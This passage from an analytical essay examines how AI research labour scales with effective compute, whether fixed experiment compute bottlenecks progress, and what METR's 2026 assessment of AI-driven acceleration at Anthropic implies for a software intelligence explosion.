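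The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also differed greatly by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for running models. Clark gives launching experiments as an example of work that current models can handle, so a task's length is an incomplete guide to whether AI can do it.

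Infobae's account of the update, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), notes that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. These changes could push the success rate up or down. Researchers will give agents more suitable tasks as they learn what agents are good at, which raises the rate, but they may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which lowers it.

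In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's data. He had read the September figures as showing that the length of task agents could complete 80 per cent of the time stayed near 15 minutes. In November he put it at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For similar data from Google, he put it at about nine minutes. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

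OpenAI's doubled success rate and Naam's nearly flat horizon contradict each other less than they seem to. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calculates a horizon by fitting a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths. One can draw the same kind of curve through OpenAI's two ranges by placing each at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| Month | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon from the curve | 80% horizon from the curve |
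|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2¼ hours | about 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moves. This is only a rough check, because two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80 per cent horizons lie far outside the range of the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards and these are unadjusted. But the check shows how both readings can come from the same results. By October, agents' success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer, so they had improved most on long tasks.

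The type of work probably explains much of this. Suppose agents always failed a quarter of the tasks at every length and always succeeded at the rest. Their success rate would be 75 per cent at every length, so they would have no 80 per cent horizon. If they then learned to do the remaining tasks, the horizon would jump from nothing to the longest task in the data. An 80 per cent horizon over mixed work therefore mainly reflects the work that agents do worst, and it could stay flat for a long time while they improved at everything else.

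Some of the gap between OpenAI's tasks and METR's also arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam reports that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times as fast, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. A constant gap of any size would not affect η, because η depends on how fast ability grows. Naam's claim that the horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted is more relevant to η, but it is based on the 80 per cent horizon, the measure most sensitive to the mix of tasks.

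According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who work on the initial stage of training said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited people with every idea. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that agents are starting to help with the part of research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly.

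### From task results to the conversion elasticity

These results strongly suggest that newer models are better at research work. But they don't give a value for η, which requires knowing how much effective compute rose and how much research labour rose as a result.

The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute. They also keep their algorithms secret, so software efficiency would be unknown even if they published their compute. Task results alone are therefore not enough to determine η. Suppose a new model does twice as much research as the last. Then η is 1 if it had twice the effective compute, and 0.25 if it had sixteen times as much.

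Besides the main training run, developers also change how they fine-tune successive models, how long the models reason and what tools they have. These changes can matter a lot. For example, Kirgis and colleagues had to switch to another model because an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, could not use their software effectively. Some of these changes count as software improvements under Eth and Davidson's definition, which includes scaffolding. But a better tool can make an old model more useful without raising the effective compute of its training, and an estimate of η that ignored this would be too high.

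A success rate also doesn't measure the quantity of labour an agent provides. If a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, delegating it saves about 0.2 hours on average at a success rate of 23 per cent (0.23 × 3 − 0.5). At 46 per cent it saves about 0.9 hours, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. If describing and checking take a full hour, delegating loses 0.3 hours at the lower rate and saves 0.4 at the higher one, so the ratio between them has no useful meaning.

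Time horizons have the same problem. If research labour rose in proportion to the horizon, the 0.45 of Whitfill and colleagues would be an estimate of η on the quality route, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute. For η to be 1, each doubling of the horizon would have to multiply a model's worth as a researcher by about 4.6; for η to be 2, the value Davidson and Houlden use, the multiple would have to be about 21. Gains this large are conceivable when a model first becomes able to finish whole projects by itself. They seem very unlikely to continue over many doublings, though nobody has measured how much a longer horizon adds to a model's worth as a researcher.

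The hours that agents work are no better as a measure, because they count the same whether the agent fails or succeeds. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that this shows how much work the company hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

One of OpenAI's surveys comes closer to measuring the agents' contribution in units of labour. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent. Taken literally, this means six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so the agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. The question was hypothetical, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity. But if a company asked the same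 question about several models and disclosed their effective compute, the answers would be more direct evidence about η than any success rate.

### Models with equal effective compute

A controlled experiment could test the assumption more directly. A developer would train two models to the same effective compute, one with old algorithms and ten times as much physical compute, the other with new algorithms that are ten times as efficient at predicting text. Both models would then get the same fine-tuning, tools and research questions, and experts would judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

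If the models did equally good research, effective compute would be a suitable scale for the quality route, at least over that range. If the model with more physical compute did better, some of the measured efficiency gain would have improved text prediction but not research. Forecasts that equate a tenfold gain from algorithms with one from chips would then be too optimistic about a software intelligence explosion, in which all the gains come from algorithms. The model with less physical compute could also do better, because a new algorithm might help more with reasoning than with prediction.

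Even if the two models did equally good research, they would not supply equal amounts of labour. Under Chinchilla scaling, the model trained with ten times the physical compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each copy would take proportionally more compute to run. The same chips could therefore run about 3.2 times as many copies of the other model. Because research labour depends on both the level of effective compute and how a developer reaches it, the experiment would have to report the quality of each model's research separately from the compute needed to run it.

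Whitfill and colleagues did something close to part of this experiment when they compared Llama and Qwen, but they measured time horizons instead of research. They found that horizons rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, as one would expect if effective compute were the right scale. But they allowed each family its own starting level, and their theory attributes any difference between those levels to algorithms, so models with equal effective compute have equal horizons by construction. Testing whether equal effective compute really gives equal horizons would require a separate measure of how efficient each family's algorithms are.

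Cost is an obstacle. Training a frontier model with old algorithms would take an enormous amount of compute and produce a model nobody needs, while small models may not be able to do research at all. Expert judgement is also expensive. In the Kirgis study, the original authors needed days to review their papers. A cheaper version could use older models that a company has already trained and research questions that are difficult but not hopeless for them, since questions that every model fails would reveal no difference between models.

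Such an experiment could also measure η by comparing one copy of a stronger model with several copies of a weaker one. With ten times the effective compute, the stronger model should match about 100 copies of its predecessor if η is 2, ten if η is 1 and three if η is 0.5. A developer could give the same research question to one copy of the new model and to teams of three, ten and 100 copies of the old one. If the team of three did as well as the new model, η would be very unlikely to be 2. If the team of 100 did worse, either η is above 2 over that range or, as Tadepalli suspects, no number of copies would be enough.

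## Whether more research labour speeds progress when experiment compute is fixed

AI systems still need chips to test their ideas, however good they become at research. If the stock of chips is fixed, a thousand times as much research labour would leave each researcher with a thousandth of the experiment compute. Research labour could then rise with effective compute, as the models assume, while research output hardly rose.

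### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists often combine two inputs in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With L for research labour and K for experiment compute, it gives a total research effort, F:

F = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F then replaces L in the feedback equation. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters relative to compute, and the exponent ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute.

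If ρ is above zero, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F can't rise above a ceiling that depends on K. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, L^a × K^(1−a), and extra labour always raises F, but less than proportionally.

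The table shows how many times F rises when labour grows and experiment compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

| Rise in labour | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | Mild complements (ρ = −0.2, σ = 0.83) | Perfect complements (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 35 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 330 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 323,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 1 |
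| Without limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 1 |

The ρ of −0.2 comes from Davidson's discussion of compute bottlenecks. He thinks the true value is higher in this simple version of the formula, partly because the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. So this column is pessimistic by his standards, and even here a thousandfold rise in labour raises research effort tenfold. But the ceiling is sensitive to the weights, falling from 32 to 7.6 if compute gets two thirds of the weight instead of half.

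Duplicated work further reduces the effect on the pace of progress. With a λ of 0.6, ten times the research effort makes progress about four times as fast, and a 32-fold limit on effort becomes an eightfold limit on speed. Davidson and Houlden also assume a median initial speed-up of eightfold, so on these numbers the feedback could add almost no further speed.

Progress can accelerate at first even if labour and compute are complements. With equal weights, one per cent more labour initially adds half a per cent to research effort, and this gain shrinks as labour grows. If r is 1.2, η is 2 and ρ is −0.2, progress can accelerate until labour has grown about fivefold, after which it slows down.

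In the long run, the outcome depends on the type of substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, derives the condition for explosive growth in each case, assuming that labour rises in proportion to software efficiency. With substitutes, λ must exceed β, as in the equation without experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas case, λ times labour's weight must exceed β. With complements, β must be negative, which means that software must get easier to improve as it gets better. A team of human researchers of constant size would then be enough to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A high enough η can make up for a low λ in the first two cases, but no value of η is enough with complements.

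### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The data include headcount, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. If companies minimise their costs, the mix of compute and labour they choose at different prices shows how easily one replaces the other.

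The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that the two are strong substitutes. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by a much larger factor than the relative price fell.

An alternative version replaces experiment compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Researchers who work on larger models plausibly need larger experiments, so the same compute allows fewer useful experiments each year. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

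The same 27 observations therefore support either a 330-fold gain from a thousandfold rise in labour or no gain at all. Neither result is reliable. The study had no direct data on experiment compute for most companies and years, so it took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, which a press report put at 1:3, and applied it everywhere. The alternative version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changes. The estimate of σ comes entirely from headcount, and reflects that companies with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive. Companies may keep hiring for many reasons unrelated to how many people an experiment needs.

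The ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is also doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent, a ratio of 9:1. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not affect the estimates, because they depend only on changes. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio rose or fell over time, the result for frontier experiments in particular could be badly wrong.

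Companies bought more compute partly because larger models worked better, but the baseline estimate treats all of this growth as a response to cheaper chips. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowers σ to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper describes this as qualitatively similar, but the baseline is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it. With equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour would then raise research effort 16-fold instead of 330-fold, and there would be a limit to how far more labour could raise it. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

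The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### A threefold cut in the returns

Ho and Whitfill calculate that fixed compute would cut the returns to research to about a third. They use the middle case, Cobb–Douglas, and put two thirds of the weight on compute, which leaves one third for labour, the input that still grows.

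This lowers their estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32. Their central estimates for the three research fields, which Chan and colleagues give as 1.2 to 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.63. All are now below 1, but in this case the conversion can still compensate. Progress would accelerate if η were above 1.6 to 2.5 for the three fields, or above 3.1 for OpenAI. Davidson and Houlden's value for η, 2, is in the middle of the range for the three fields.

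Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for fixed compute. If they had cut it by two thirds and kept their other adjustments, their median would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, so this one judgement matters as much as the doubling they applied for better models.

A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* expects that, with a fixed human staff, a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute implies nearly the same slowdown, 1.9-fold, if λ is 0.6. Both figures are judgements rather than independent measurements.

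The commenter expects a larger slowdown, about 3.5-fold, once AI does all the research, because the researchers then run on chips too. If labour is plentiful and experiments are scarce, a developer can run fewer AI researchers and use the freed chips for experiments. But if half of the chips run researchers at the start, moving all of those chips to experiments would only double experiment compute, which is little help against a thousandfold shortage.

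### Ways around the shortage

Davidson answers the bottleneck argument by saying that researchers could run smaller experiments, that better software reduces the compute an experiment needs, and that better researchers choose their experiments better.

Much of AI research already consists of smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, researchers who can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But this advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck if it stays constant as labour grows. For the number of experiments to keep up with a thousandfold rise in labour, researchers would have to learn to predict from runs a millionth of the frontier size.

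That may be hard, because some improvements matter much more at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A simple extrapolation to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, so a researcher who had tested only at the smallest scale would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage at large scale.

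Yet the researchers found this pattern with small runs. They saw the advantage growing and projected it forwards, and the reply about smaller experiments requires that skill. But they couldn't check the projection, which extends five orders of magnitude beyond their largest run. Epoch AI considers the compute-bottleneck argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

Some improvements work at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that techniques such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, help even very small models. It is unclear how much more progress such techniques can bring. In the comparison between the LSTM and later transformers, they contributed very little, and most of the gain came from two changes whose value grows with scale.

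Scale also creates a problem that more testing cannot solve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme model in which a system's capability is its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A is the quality of its algorithms. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because computing budgets were growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

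Eth and Davidson argue that experiments can come to need less compute, since better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Whitfill and Wu, and Chan and colleagues, object in notes that this leaves the number of frontier experiments unchanged. If an experiment has to be about as large as a frontier run, and software makes both equally efficient, the developer can run only as many experiments as before.

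Whether this objection works depends on how the developer uses the gain. On the quality route, training runs stay as large as before, so the developer can't run any more full-scale tests and the objection holds. On the copies route, a fourfold gain in efficiency means a full-scale test needs only a quarter of the compute, so the same chips can run four times as many. The numbers of experiments and researchers both increase, so research effort would keep growing even if the two were perfect complements. If many improvements depend on scale, however, the copies route only partly avoids the objection, because a developer who trains smaller models loses some of the benefit of those improvements.

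Choosing experiments better is a more promising way for higher-quality research labour to speed progress. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. A developer with such a system could skip many experiments that would fail. This gain is also limited, because if one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, perfect foresight would raise the yield twentyfold, and any further gain would have to come from ideas that are individually worth more.

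An elasticity of substitution of exactly zero is hard to believe, because it would mean that a company with a well-chosen mix of researchers and chips gained nothing from extra chips unless it also hired more people. Researchers say they want more compute, presumably because they could use it. This is good evidence against perfect complements for small changes, but weak evidence about a thousandfold change in one input.

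### What a bottleneck would refute

A shortage of experiments could prevent a software intelligence explosion even if the assumption about research labour were right. If η were 2 for every doubling of software efficiency, and AI systems were worth ever more human researchers, progress could still slow down because there were too few chips to run their experiments. Slow progress would therefore be poor evidence against the conversion. Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion in 49 per cent of cases, but his model explicitly leaves out bottlenecks from experiment and training compute, so the figure is presumably too high if those bottlenecks are real.

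Chalmers allowed that a more intelligent system might fail to be a better designer. A compute bottleneck would look much the same from outside, since smarter systems would not produce proportionately better successors. But Chalmers was considering systems that lack the ability to design, whereas a compute bottleneck would leave capable systems without the means to test their designs. If a developer doubled the experiment compute of a strong research system and a weak one, the strong system should benefit more if compute is the bottleneck, and the two should benefit equally if intelligence doesn't help with design.

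Limited experiment compute also makes the effective-compute assumption more like Good's premise of self-improving intelligence. Additional copies of the same researcher can spend longer planning each test, but they are no better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If more efficient training doesn't free enough compute, growth has to come from researchers who learn more from each experiment than their predecessors could. Relying on copies was attractive because it didn't require AI systems to become more intelligent, and a shortage of experiments would take away part of that advantage.

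### Tests of the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also want scaling studies that check whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu likewise planned randomised trials to estimate σ.

Researchers have done some of the scaling work, including the comparison of transformers and LSTMs, but only with runs of up to about 10¹⁸ operations. No one appears to have run the randomised trial. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they would like companies to produce. In their version, teams would receive random amounts of both labour and experiment compute, which they noted would be expensive.

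They suggest two cheaper versions. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The survey could detect near-perfect complements, where doubling the researchers alone would achieve nothing, but it could hardly distinguish the other cases. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 47 per cent if labour and compute are substitutes, 41 per cent under Cobb–Douglas and 40 per cent if they are mild complements, and no manager can estimate progress that precisely.

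The other version uses AI labour instead of human labour, which makes much larger differences in group size affordable. A company could give the same experiment budget to two groups of agents, one a hundred times as large as the other. In the table above, the larger group's research effort would be 35 times as great with substitutes, 10 times with Cobb–Douglas and 6 times with mild complements, although duplicated work would bring the measured results closer together. The agents would also have to be good enough for extra labour to help, and the Kirgis study gives some reason to doubt that they are. The company would therefore need to repeat the comparison with a larger experiment budget to find out whether compute or the agents' ability was limiting the research.

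## What the acceleration measured in 2026 shows

The most direct evidence on the whole feedback loop comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in the research.

METR's staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on running agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, though not on the most sensitive topics.

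### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as many points in that year as in the previous two.

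METR's overall judgement, which also draws on its other evidence, is less precise. It covers only well-specified tasks and puts the increase at about twofold in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and members of its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic had published lower figures. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at the released models could still argue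 that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The case against that view therefore depends largely on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate would have been 20 per cent higher, the speed-up would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. The choice of earlier rate also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI a plausible cause of the increase, so a company could double its average pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its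 stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

METR also points out that AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader improvement. It may also understate it, since the score has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Speaking of "two years of progress" also assumes that a point on the index is worth the same at any level, and Ord raised the same problem of scale about intelligence. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for METR in August 2026. Such counts don't rely on benchmarks, but a rise in mathematical discoveries would mainly show that AI had become useful to mathematicians, which could happen without AI improving any faster.

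Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the cause, the most important part of the finding, with the least public evidence.

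### What caused it

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It had Anthropic's compute figures for each area of training, so it could compare how fast compute grew before and after October 2025. Compute presumably kept growing, but it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder, because it means estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Cotra notes that the reasons for this conclusion were redacted.

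Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI systems invent it. If Anthropic found an unusually good method in late 2025, its models' scores would have risen faster even if its researchers had done all the work without AI.

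Taken at face value, the 80 per cent figure means that AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.72 times its old level.

### How much labour that implies

Cotra argues that AI must have increased research labour by much more than it increased the pace of progress. If software and training compute each normally account for half of progress, and training compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts this multiple at two to three, allowing for uncertainty about how large the speed-up was and how much of it AI caused.

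Better software also depends on experiments, and Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally and combine in the Cobb–Douglas form. Tripling the pace of software progress then requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so she thinks the necessary increase in labour may by now be about tenfold.

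METR's result justifies a wider range than this. If AI caused all of the acceleration, then by the same arithmetic an overall speed-up of 1.3 implies a 2.6-fold increase in labour, and a speed-up of 3 implies a 25-fold increase.

Cotra finds some support in informal polls at Anthropic, where staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. With her equal weights, a twelvefold increase in labour makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. If labour gets only a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, progress is 1.6 times as fast. Both figures are within METR's range, so the polls can't show which weight is right.

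METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't carry over fully to the company. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating such effects. Workers elsewhere report much smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubts even those. However, these workers were using the tools of early 2026 rather than Anthropic's latest internal model.

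Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note based on this figure, Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR dispute this conclusion. In the simplest standard model, with coding as a third of the work, eight times the code gives exactly twice the output (the cube root of 8). But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful increase in code is only fourfold and output rises 1.6-fold.

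On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's figure is a minimum and predates the newest internal models, so it doesn't contradict METR's. But if METR's is right, AI must be contributing much more than a doubling of each researcher's output.

Most of that contribution probably comes from helping people with their own work. If AI did a quarter of the research by itself, people would have only a third more time for the rest. For labour to rise sixfold, AI would also have to make them 4.5 times as fast at the work they still did. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

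### Why the result does not fix η

The simplest way to turn METR's result into an elasticity is to compare the speed-up with the growth of effective compute. Suppose effective compute rose tenfold over the year, its usual rate, while AI made progress 1.72 times as fast. The elasticity is then log 1.72 divided by log 10, or about 0.24.

That figure is far below the values of 0.5 to 2 in the models, but it measures something else. η is the elasticity of AI's research labour, and 0.24 is the elasticity of the overall pace of progress. To get from one to the other, one has to take account of everything between them. The table does this in stages, assuming that:

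- software normally supplies half of overall progress,
- labour and experiments have equal weight,
- λ is 0.6, and
- AI at first added a fifth to the work of a human staff that stayed the same size.

The last column uses an 80-fold rise in effective compute instead of a tenfold one, because a year with 1.9 times the usual progress should multiply effective compute by about 10^1.9, or roughly 80.

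| What rose | Rise | Elasticity if effective compute rose 10-fold | Elasticity if it rose 80-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of progress | 1.72-fold | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Pace of software progress | 2.4-fold | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Labour, counted as faster researchers | 6-fold | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Labour, counted as more researchers | 20-fold | 1.3 | 0.68 |
| AI's part of the labour | 110-fold | 2.1 | 1.1 |

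The same measurement therefore fits nearly every value of η in the literature. The third and fourth rows differ because Cotra measures labour by speed, and making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers. With a λ of 0.6, it would take about 46 researchers at normal speed to match one who is ten times as fast.

The last row is the closest to η and also the least certain. If AI had already doubled the staff's labour at the start, instead of adding a fifth, its contribution would have risen only about 39-fold, and the two elasticities would fall to 1.6 and 0.8. Some of the rise may also have come from Anthropic spending more on running agents rather than from better models. If the compute for agents grew 2.5-fold, that alone would supply 2.5 times the labour with no gain in quality, and the figures in the last row would fall to 1.7 and 0.9. But improvements are getting harder to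 find, so AI must have supplied more labour than the table assumes, which would raise both figures.

METR saw many of the numbers that would narrow this range, including Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute and agent spending, but it lacked a good measure of AI labour that did not depend on the pace of progress. The polls are the nearest substitute. The Indian Express reports that the twelvefold figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model had four times the effective compute of Mythos 5 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the elasticity would be 0.5 measured in speed, or 0.83 measured in researchers. A proper calculation would need the real compute figures and a better survey, because these polls are too casual to support one.

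### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

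One year's acceleration is compatible with very different futures. Suppose again that effective compute used to rise tenfold a year and that AI has made progress 1.72 times as fast. The next ten tenfold increases will take 5.8 years if that was a single step up, but 1.4 years if each increase makes progress 1.72 times as fast again. The average pace up to now is the same in both cases, so METR's headline ratio can't be used to distinguish them. METR reports signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which is some evidence against a single step. Ord's warning about local measurements still applies, because even a rising rate may level off.

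The case for compounding also depends on AI's contribution continuing to grow as improvements get harder to find. Cotra points out that Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to offset that difficulty at the new pace, so AI's contribution has to grow just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If Anthropic's pace stayed constant for another year, it therefore wouldn't mean its AI systems had stopped getting better at research.

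METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which came closest to limiting progress.

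This finding doesn't answer the question about experiments in a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips is fixed in that scenario and Anthropic's compute was still growing. METR's confident statement also concerns training compute, and a developer can speed up its experiments by giving them a larger share of its chips without increasing training compute. Even with full data on experiments, a year with changes of this size would reveal little about how easily labour replaces them. With equal weights on labour and experiments, a 20-fold rise in labour increases research effort 4.5-fold in the Cobb–Douglas case and 3.6-fold if the two are mild complements. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about how much labour rose.

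The result suggests how much Anthropic could do with software alone, at least at first. If training compute used to supply half of its progress and hasn't sped up, software now supplies 1.4 of the 1.9. If training compute stopped growing, progress would initially still be about 40 per cent faster than it was before October 2025. How long that could last depends on how much of the software progress relied on a growing supply of experiment compute.

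### Speed and judgement

AI that speeds up AI research is evidence that the second condition of self-applicable intelligence holds, at least for well-specified work. Anthropic's models seem to have become more useful for making better models as they became more capable. METR's evidence comes from a working company, whereas Chalmers had to rely on a comparison with Turing.

But the condition also requires that a more capable system can create systems that a less capable one could not. An acceleration can't show this, because METR measures progress by how long it would have taken at the earlier rate. If Anthropic's researchers make two years of progress in one year, they reach the point they would have reached a year later anyway. Faster chips also speed up AI research without being able to design AI systems.

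AI's contribution to choosing what to research matters more here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. McCandlish similarly summarises METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the same weakness.

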